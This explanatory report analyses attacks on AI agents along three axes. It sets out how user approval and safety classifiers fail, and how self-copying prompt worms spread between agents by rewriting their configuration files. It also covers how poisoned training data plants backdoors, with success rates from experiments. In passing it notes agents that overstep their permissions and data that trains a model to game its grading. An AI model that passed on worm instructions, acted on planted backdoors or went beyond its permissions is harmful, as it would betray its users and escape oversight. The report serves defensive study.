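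Most of these were accidents, with injected instructions playing a part in only 21 of the 290. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost scratch file. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The two figures are compatible, since one is a share of reported harms and the other a share of all actions, nearly all of them harmless, but an attacker will aim for the irreversible ones.

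### Scales built on the person's role

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and notes the later levels for self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) groups current scales for AI agents by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues' scale measures the user's role. The TrustX framework adopts this scale, with stricter governance at the higher levels.

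| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Nearest retained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Direct the work; the agent acts only on request | Review |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and take over at any time | Review of the plan, then interrupt |
| 3 | Consultant | Comment on the plan, pause the agent, request changes | Review of the plan, then interrupt |
| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential actions and clear obstacles | Review of those actions only |
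| 5 | Observer | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | Interrupt, by stopping everything |

The last column is an attempt to translate the scale, and control doesn't decrease steadily down it. An approver has the strongest kind of control over some actions but may have no say over the rest. If the agent doesn't classify a change of bank account as consequential, the clerk never sees it. Feng and colleagues concede that agents may find it hard to determine which actions are consequential.

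The scale also doesn't cover whether the user can undo what the system did, because it describes only the user's part during the task. The second-highest of four levels in an older scale, from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), appears to include the user's power to correct, override and compensate for automatic decisions afterwards. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI system. The supplier in the invoice example issued no request and so has no role on their scale.

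Their proposed test for assigning a level has a different purpose again. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more human help until the agent passes a set share of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that needs none may still have an excellent stop button, and one that needs constant help may have none. (The "user interaction" entry in CVSS, a common severity score for software flaws, is different too, as it records only whether an attack needs a user to do something.)

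### Whether approval is real control

In theory, a system that asks permission before each action gives its user the most control. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they do push back when the question seems worth their time.

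Many users had also turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run automatically. Users seem to rely on automatic approval more as they gain experience. In the earlier usage study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same span, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). So experienced users were partly replacing advance review with interruption. But they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and it's unclear how many would have spotted an attack. They also had little time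 to do so, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

For its August article, Anthropic commissioned a more direct test. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to look dangerous.

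Other researchers' experiments also found weak review. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, but the participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they caught it, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

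Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps shown to users. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier round, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

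Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the information the reviewer needs. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who approves an ordinary command to build a program, unaware that one of the program's components will read his private login key during the build. Attackers can also influence the reviewer through the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports experiments with agents that suggest actions for a user to authorise. The full attack raised the rate at which users authorised the attacker's chosen target by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played the users, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

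It is sensible to record the level of control that the settings allow and to put evidence about the reviewer's attention in a separate note. Analysts can agree on whether a clerk had to release the payment, even though they may never agree on how carefully she looked. If she had switched the prompts off, the level is no longer "review".

Retained control is also separate from safety. Claude Code's current default, auto mode, passes riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, whereas people approved most of them. The user no longer reviews these actions and can mostly just interrupt or undo them, and so keeps less control even though fewer attacks would get through. But in an earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped,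 and warned against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### The odds of stopping an attack with several steps

A weak reviewer might still do well against a long attack, because he needs to catch only one bad step. Suppose he catches a share *p* of bad steps, and the attack has *n* bad steps that need his approval. If his decisions are independent, he misses all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so his chance of stopping the attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

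Suppose the fraudulent invoice leads the agent to take five steps: open an attachment, run a script in it, look up the supplier's record, change the account number and send the payment. If *p* is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, the clerk would miss all five about 48% of the time (0.864⁵) and stop the attack about 52% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a single step.

But each step is probably not an independent chance to catch the attack. An average of 13.6% could mean that every reviewer catches about one bad step in seven, or that 13.6% of reviewers catch every bad step and the rest catch none. In the second case, the chance of stopping the attack is 13.6% no matter how many steps it has. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, so the results fit both possibilities. The truth is probably somewhere in between. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners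 caught 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57%.

A reviewer's attention also depends on what has just happened. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to relax people again. If an attacker's bad steps come late in a long, uneventful session, a reviewer may catch only 5% of them, which gives a 23% chance of catching at least one of five.

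Some steps are harder to judge than others. Participants caught between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. Attackers have some choice of steps, so an attacker who knows which actions look routine can build an attack mostly from those.

Reviewers as different as a person and a classifier can still miss the same commands. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. If the testers' judgement had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught 6. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, out of 1,053.

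The formula also counts an attack as stopped if the reviewer catches any step. But if the script in the second step has already sent the supplier list to the fraudster, the fraudster still has the list even if a clerk refuses the payment in the fifth step.

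## How far does the harm spread?

Control and spread are related, because the clerk who can still cancel a payment can keep the damage small. But spread also depends on what the attacked system is connected to, and a company has no control over what happens at its suppliers. The last column of the 2026 table, impact scope, covers spread. Zhang and colleagues list five entries in that column but only four steps in their text, which ends with harm that spreads from one system to another and omits harm that spreads to other organisations.

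### Five levels

The email assistant can illustrate all five:

1. *One output.* Hidden text in an email makes the assistant leave a deadline out of one summary. The next summary is correct.
2. *One session.* The text stays in the context window and distorts every answer until the employee closes the conversation.
3. *Stored state.* The assistant saves a false bank account number in the company's address book, and the number is still there next month.
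4. *Connected systems.* The accounting program copies the false number from the address book and prints it on payment orders.
5. *Other organisations.* The assistant forwards the hidden text to a supplier, whose own assistant acts on it.

An analyst records the highest level that the harm reaches. It helps to count only places where somebody is worse off. If the assistant sends a file to a fraudster's mailbox, that does not by itself raise the attack to the fifth level, because the fraudster's mail provider is not harmed.

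### Duration, breadth and propagation

This axis combines duration, breadth and propagation. The lower three levels (one output, one session and stored state) describe how long an effect lasts, while the top two (connected systems and other organisations) describe how many places it reaches. Zhang and colleagues also use the word "cascade" for the top two levels, which suggests that the harm spreads on its own.

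A payment that the bank cannot recall is permanent, but it affects only the company and the supplier still waiting for its money. Analysts who read the column correctly could still classify this payment in three ways. One might choose stored state because a bank balance has changed. Another might choose connected systems because the agent acted through the bank's software, and a third might choose other organisations because the supplier has not been paid.

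Suppose somebody edits a public web page so that thousands of people's assistants say a shop closes at six o'clock instead of seven. Each wrong answer is a single output that the user forgets within the day, but the error reaches so many households and offices that its breadth is far greater than the payment's.

| Case | How long each effect lasts | How many it touches | Does it pass itself on? | How bad is it? |
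|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment the bank cannot recall | Permanently | Two companies | No | Serious for both |
| A wrong closing time on a web page | Minutes | Thousands of people | No | Trivial |
| A harmless chain letter that agents save and repeat | Until somebody deletes it | Grows with every copy | Yes | A nuisance |

Dehghantanha's table of attacks on agents already lists persistence in its own column, separate from the notes on impact. The entries are places where hostile material can survive, and they include the session, the search index, the agent's memory, the software update channel and the network of agents. They don't give durations, but an analyst can still record that a poisoned index outlasts a poisoned conversation without also deciding how many people it affects.

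The five levels are still a handy summary, but two attacks at the same level may have little else in common. An analyst who uses the levels should also record each attack's duration and breadth, and whether it propagates.

### Severity, and a seven-step alternative

The table's last column shows how bad the harm is, a fourth quantity that impact scope does not measure. One wrong output from a system that calculates drug doses could kill a patient, while a harmless joke could reach every company in a country.

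Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, warn about the same confusion in a scale of their own, which they presented at a European conference on cyber warfare in 2024. They grade a vulnerability by how far it takes an AI system from what its creator intended:

| Step | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Works correctly, or other safeguards correct the deviation |
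| 2 | Works as intended, but less well |
| 3 | Does nothing, or becomes unavailable |
| 4 | Takes unintended actions within its normal bounds, which the attacker cannot steer |
| 5 | Takes unintended actions within its normal bounds, which the attacker steers |
| 6 | Takes unintended actions outside its bounds, which the attacker cannot steer |
| 7 | Takes unintended actions outside its bounds, which the attacker steers |

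Their example of how spread differs from severity is a self-driving car. An attack that disables the collision-avoidance system is at step 3, and one that gives the attacker control of the computer behind the car's entertainment screen is at step 7, although the first is much more likely to kill someone.

The scale measures how much control the attacker has over the system, not how far the harm spreads. If the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction to send out the payroll file, the attack is at step 5 because the attacker is directing an action the assistant is permitted to take. It stays at step 5 whether this happens at one company or a thousand. The upper four steps also combine two separate yes-or-no questions into one ranking, namely whether the attacker steers the actions and whether the actions go beyond the system's bounds. Pispa and Halunen put a robot arm that flails beyond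 its limits at step 6, above a car that an attacker can brake or accelerate on command at step 5, which seems hard to defend as a ranking of danger.

The paper also numbers its scale inconsistently, describing it as starting at zero but printing it from 1 to 7. It then assigns level 3, for unsteered actions within bounds, to a stop sign that a car misreads, but that category is number 4 on the printed list. Anyone pooling records from several analysts would have to check which numbering each analyst used.

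### The reproduction number

Propagation should be classified separately because it determines whether an attack grows beyond the systems the attacker compromised directly. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of new cases that one case causes. For an attack on computers, *R* is the number of systems that one compromised system contacts, multiplied by the chance that each contact succeeds.

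Suppose hidden text tells an email assistant to forward the text to ten correspondents, and one in five of them has an assistant that obeys. Each compromised assistant then compromises two more on average, so *R* = 10 × 0.2 = 2. Starting from one assistant, the first three rounds add two, four and eight more. The tenth adds 1,024, bringing the total to 2,047. Growth slows only when the text mostly reaches assistants already compromised.

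If better filters cut the chance from one in five to one in twenty, *R* falls to 0.5. The expected total from one compromised assistant is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. For any *R* below one, the total is 1/(1 − *R*), so it would be 10 at an *R* of 0.9. The filters still let some copies through, but the outbreak dies out. The attacker can make it larger only by sending more emails himself.

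The count of contacts has to cover the whole time a system stays compromised. An assistant that infects only 0.6 others a day will infect more than twelve if nobody cleans it for three weeks.

### Worms made of text

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 2024, researchers showed that a piece of text could behave like one. Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm, was a prompt that got an email assistant to copy it into outgoing mail, where another assistant would pick it up. Prompt Infection, from the same year, passed a hostile prompt between the agents in a simulated group.

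Two papers from 2026 tried to go further. One is *AgentWorm*, by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the five-level table. It describes Morris II as a toy case whose text travelled one hop and stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. The team's worm targets unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that can chat with other agents in shared channels. The attack starts with one message. If the receiving agent complies, it writes the worm's instructions into the configuration file it loads at every start. It then carries out the attacker's command at each restart and sends the instructions to other agents it meets.

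The team tested three routes (a link to a web page, a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and text sent straight into the chat) with three kinds of attacker command and five models. They ran 50 trials of each combination, 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, ran after a restart and spread to another agent. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. Skills had the highest success rate, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct text and 51% for web pages.

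Success rates across the five models ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the experiment provides no evidence about agents that run on those companies' models. The infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

Language models also copy messages imprecisely. In separate tests of up to five hops, chains that spread by direct text averaged 3.0 hops. Each model reworded the message slightly, so an order from a "coordinator" might become a suggestion from a peer, and later agents took it less seriously. Chains that spread by skills or web links lasted longer, averaging 4.8 and 4.1 hops, because every agent fetched the same file.

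Zhang, Wei and colleagues then estimated a reproduction number, the number of new infections each infected agent causes per cycle of interaction. They assumed that each agent talks to five others per cycle, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5. The agents never removed the instructions by themselves. The text was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 trials that included this test. The projection therefore assumes that people clean up a share γ of infected agents in each cycle. With *k* contacts and a success chance of *p*, one infected agent becomes 1 + *kp* infected agents after a cycle, and a share 1 − γ of them remain after cleanup. The worm spreads if (1 + *kp*)(1 − γ) is greater than one.

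| Contacts per cycle | Chance of success | Cleaned per cycle | Growth per cycle | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 5% | × 4.94 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5% | × 2.85 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 50% | × 1.50 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 5% | × 1.55 | about 90% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 50% | × 0.82 | 0% |

The last two rows have the same contacts and chance of success, and both produce 0.63 new infections per cycle. The worm takes over in one and dies out in the other because agents stay infected longer in the row where it takes over.

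The success rates in this model were measured, but the five contacts and the idea that any agent may meet any other are assumptions. Real agents probably talk to the same few partners repeatedly, which would slow a worm down. The team also expects slower spread outside the testbed, where other messages would distract the agents and people might notice odd requests to change a configuration file.

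In one of their defence tests, the worm spread without doing damage. When they restricted the agents' ability to run commands, the attacker's command never ran, so the success rate was zero by their definition. But the instructions still got into the file in 75% of trials and reached other agents in 70%. A company that looked only for damage would have missed the spread. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where changes to the file disappear when the session ends, stopped the worm completely. None of the 50 saved or active configurations the team found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

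Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, addressed the problem that models reword the text they pass on, which can stop a worm from spreading. They used one model to write candidate texts, another to summarise and paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. The worm then spread through three agent frameworks without any user clicking on anything, and one three-hop chain crossed from one framework to another. It relied on files that the agents reread on a schedule, such as task lists.

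Zha and Wang describe the agents' compliance rate only as "high" or "lower", depending on where the file enters the prompt, so nobody can calculate a reproduction number from their results. They also withhold the frameworks' names while the developers work on fixes, so other researchers can't yet repeat the experiment.

All four worms ran in test environments, so the experiments show that text can spread between agents, but not that it has done so among agents in ordinary use. They can't rule out such spread either, because a worm of this kind might look like agents exchanging routine setup advice.

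### The package worms of May and June 2026

The self-spreading attacks that reached AI developers outside the laboratory in 2026 were ordinary software. They spread through npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, in six minutes, according to TanStack's review, which InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised over 170 packages that day across npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python.

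A variant called Miasma followed at the start of June. Microsoft (2026) found it in more than 90 versions of 32 packages, all published under a Red Hat name. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the 32 packages and traces them to a GitHub account that an attacker took over through a malicious code editor extension. Days later, GitHub staff disabled 73 of Microsoft's own code repositories because of the same worm (Paganini, *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories*, 2026). Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages from unrelated publishers in another wave.

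Microsoft's analysis of that larger wave explains how the worm copied itself:

1. A programmer, or a server that builds software automatically, installs an infected package.
2. npm runs the package's "preinstall" script before the installation finishes. This is a normal feature that needs no further click.
3. The script searches the machine for passwords and access keys.
4. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it downloads the other packages that the key's owner maintains, inserts itself, raises the version number and publishes them as updates.
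5. Other people's machines install the updates.

No language model is involved in these steps, so safety training for models has no effect on the package worm. AgentWorm needed a model to accept an instruction at every hop, and some attempts failed because models refused or garbled the text. The package worm needed only an accessible key and a computer that runs scripts as designed, and every copy was exact.

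The worm also used stolen GitHub keys to add configuration files for Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code to people's projects. According to Microsoft, later use of either tool could start the worm again. Red Hat likewise found altered files meant to infect developers who opened the project folder. This route also seems to depend on a program running the commands in its settings, rather than on someone manipulating a model. It is still closer to an attack on an AI system than the npm route is, because the attacker gets in through a file that configures the AI tool.

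The victims included AI companies. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm hit two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them, and everyone using its Mac apps had to update. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit on the same day. The theft at OpenAI counts as an ordinary intrusion under the rule for telling such intrusions from attacks on AI systems.

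Counts of packages and downloads give only a rough idea of breadth. The packages in the May wave had a total of 518 million downloads, according to SC Media's summary of a quarterly review by the security organisation OWASP. The Red Hat packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Both numbers measure how popular the packages were, but most of those downloads were presumably of clean versions, and one build server may download the same package hundreds of times.

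Accounts of how far Miasma spread also conflict. Microsoft describes a wide "blast radius" that extends through other software into thousands of projects. Red Hat says that the packages were parts of its own web console, that it released no new version of the console while they were infected, and that it would not expect customers to install them. The companies have different interests, since Microsoft sells tools for detecting such attacks and Red Hat has a reputation to protect. But Microsoft is also describing how far the worm could have spread, while Red Hat is describing how much harm it has found. An entry for impact scope should state which of the two it records.

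None of these reports gives a reproduction number, but the defences they recommend would lower it. npm can refuse to run installation scripts, which removes step 2, or wait a set time before accepting a new version, by which point somebody may have found and removed the infection. OpenAI was already introducing a waiting period when the worm struck, but the two infected devices had not yet received the new settings. Cleaning up is riskier than with most infections. Microsoft found that Miasma plants a decoy access key, and that cancelling the key can trigger a command that deletes everything in the owner's home folder.

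## Where does training-time poisoning fall on the three axes?

Someone who poisons training data only has to reach the data, because the developer then copies the result into every installation of the model, whereas a worm has to reach every machine it infects. Zhang and colleagues did not give these attacks a row in their five-level table, so an analyst has to infer their position from how they work.

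### How planted text becomes behaviour

Suppose the company trains its email assistant further on past correspondence, and a fraudster knows this. The attack takes five steps:

1. The fraudster sends the company a few hundred harmless-looking emails. Each mentions an invented product, followed by a quoted reply that gives his own phone number as that of the accounts department.
2. The company gathers its old mail and filters out the junk. Some of his emails get through.
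3. The training program shows the model a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word more likely. It does this for the fraudster's emails as for all the others.
4. The company tests the new model on ordinary questions. None of them mentions the invented product, so the model does well and goes into service.
5. Months later somebody mentions the product, and the assistant gives out the fraudster's number.

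By then the company may have deleted the emails. Only a slight change spread over billions of weights remains, and nobody can find it by searching for the phone number.

Mathematically, this is one optimisation problem inside another. Let *D* be the developer's own data, *P* the attacker's additions and *θ* the model's weights. *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data, and *A* measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is to

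choose *P* to maximise *A*(*θ*\*), where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* ∪ *P*),

usually with a limit on the size of *P*. In words, the developer finds the weights that best fit all the data, and the attacker picks his additions so that the best-fitting weights do what he wants. Training can work perfectly and still produce the attacker's result.

Suppose a program learns the usual size of a supplier's invoice by averaging past ones, since the average minimises the squared error. It has 1,000 honest invoices averaging $100, and a fraudster wants to raise the average to $110 so that his inflated bills look normal. If he can submit invoices of up to $500, he needs 26 of them. With 10,000 honest invoices he would need 257, which is about 2.5% of the data in both cases.

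For a neural network, an exact solution would mean retraining the model for every candidate *P*, and the attacker rarely knows *D*. Vassilev and colleagues describe shortcuts, such as mislabelling examples, or designing the poison against a substitute model and hoping it also works on the real one. In most experiments on large language models, researchers skip the optimisation, write examples of the behaviour they want, and measure how many are needed to produce it.

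### Four kinds of poisoning

| Kind | What the attacker alters | Which inputs go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Nearly all | Spam padded with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter starts blocking legitimate mail |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | A few that the attacker chose | Altered ransomware samples that led the scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify one ransomware family |
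| Backdoor | Usually training data | Any that contain the trigger | A small patch that changes how a classifier labels any picture |
| Model poisoning | Weights or code | Any of the above | A downloadable model that already contains a backdoor |

Availability poisoning is the easiest to notice because it lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, which targeted poisoning and backdoors barely change. Model poisoning is a particular problem in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the weight changes to a central server. A dishonest participant can send harmful changes, though most backdoors planted this way fade if they stop taking part. A backdoor in a published model can persist even after a customer trains the model further.

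Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after Twitter users began teaching it. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter. The third is the VirusTotal case. Attackers could watch these systems change, whereas someone who poisons a language model's web data has to wait for the next model to see the effect.

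### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier studies of language models assumed, as in the invoice example, that an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

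Each poisoned document had a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team measured the output's perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

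The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, so about one token in 29,000 was poisoned. The largest trained on 260 billion, so the share was about one in 620,000. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller. A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to contradict what the model learns about it from the poison, whereas every honest invoice pulls the average back towards $100.

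When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

However, a backdoor that produces gibberish is about the simplest kind. It could make a model useless on some topic, but it wouldn't steal data. The team did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a data-stealing backdoor in a frontier model.

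In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the mass of web text that a model learns from first, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model had 4 billion parameters and 0.1% of its data poisoned. When the trigger was a folder path containing a certain company's name, 92.7% of test prompts set off that model's backdoor at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, 10.5% did. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests.

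The team also tried less poison with the rare string, in one training run per rate. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, but on only 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lower rate still required 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, with about as many tokens in total. So 250 documents is not a general threshold. The folder-path trigger might need less poison than the rare string, but the team didn't test it at the lower rates.

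### Getting the poison into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could control 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to, at a cost of $60 a year in July 2023 prices. To test such an attack, the team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of trials. The team also described a way to poison Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

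The team looked for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick and found none. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted fingerprint checks on downloaded files. But three large collections released later in 2023 had no fingerprints. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same weakness in CommonPool, another collection that users download from a list of links. Of the 12.8 million links in its smallest version, 9.8 million still worked.

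A fingerprint also doesn't help if the poison was already on the page when the dataset's maker first visited. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Together, these rates give about a 0.13% chance of success per page. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million. A bot could post on that many pages, but the team only simulated the comments, and real websites may block bots.

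They also tested whether this kind of poison affects a model, using planted text that praised one of two rival companies. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to act as an assistant. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoor better. The trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary training conversations can correct an opinion that a model expresses everywhere but seldom affect a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. Neither team trained a model near the size of a frontier model.

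Some people already publish poisoned data as a protest against AI companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied three tools used for this. One is Poison Fountain, which feeds crawlers text and code containing planted errors. Two thirds of its code samples were defective, yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The other two are tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training set. They traced the material only into datasets, so it is unknown whether it has changed any model.

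### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In the gibberish experiment, extra clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes a backdoor work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself even when that output seems unrelated. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

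Their explanation is that "Michael" and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link the German to either. It mostly links the German to the task, which is the stronger signal but is absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the task without the German, so including them makes training link the German to the name instead.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The share *L* of the trait that appears when somebody uses the trigger is

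*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an *L* of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. As clean data grows without limit, *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. That fits what Souly and colleagues found, although the formula describes a different experiment.

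The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding clean digits raised the backdoor's success from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another test, the poisoned data paired a prompt that asked the model to game its grading with answers that did so. Adding clean answers raised the rate of broadly harmful responses under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. In the test that measured German output, unrelated clean data produced none. The team used small language models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test pretraining.

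A developer therefore can't clear a suspicious batch by training a test model on it and finding nothing wrong. An older defence that Vassilev and colleagues describe adds examples one at a time and rejects any that lower the model's accuracy. It would probably miss this kind of poison too, since a backdoor hardly affects accuracy.

### One attack in two places on the access axis

Most kinds of poisoning need only one access channel. Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, since the trigger has to appear in both. A record with separate entries for preparation and execution has room for the two:

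| Attack | What the attacker has to obtain | Where his material is when the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability or targeted poisoning | Training data | Weights |
| Backdoor, attacker types the trigger | Training data, then input | Weights and prompt |
| Backdoor, attacker puts the trigger in an email or web page | Training data, then content | Weights and content |
| Backdoor, trigger occurs naturally | Training data | Weights |
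| Altered weights file | Model | Weights |

The fourth row is an exception to the remark, which Vassilev and colleagues made about predictive systems more than a year before Hu and colleagues published their experiment. When the trigger is a folder path that the victim's own staff use, the attacker needs no access after planting the poison. More people could carry out this version because it requires access only to {training data} rather than {training data, input}. It also had the higher success rate.

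How much the double requirement limits an attacker depends on the system. Anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot. An outsider could reach the company's assistant by putting the trigger in an email, which is nearly as easy.

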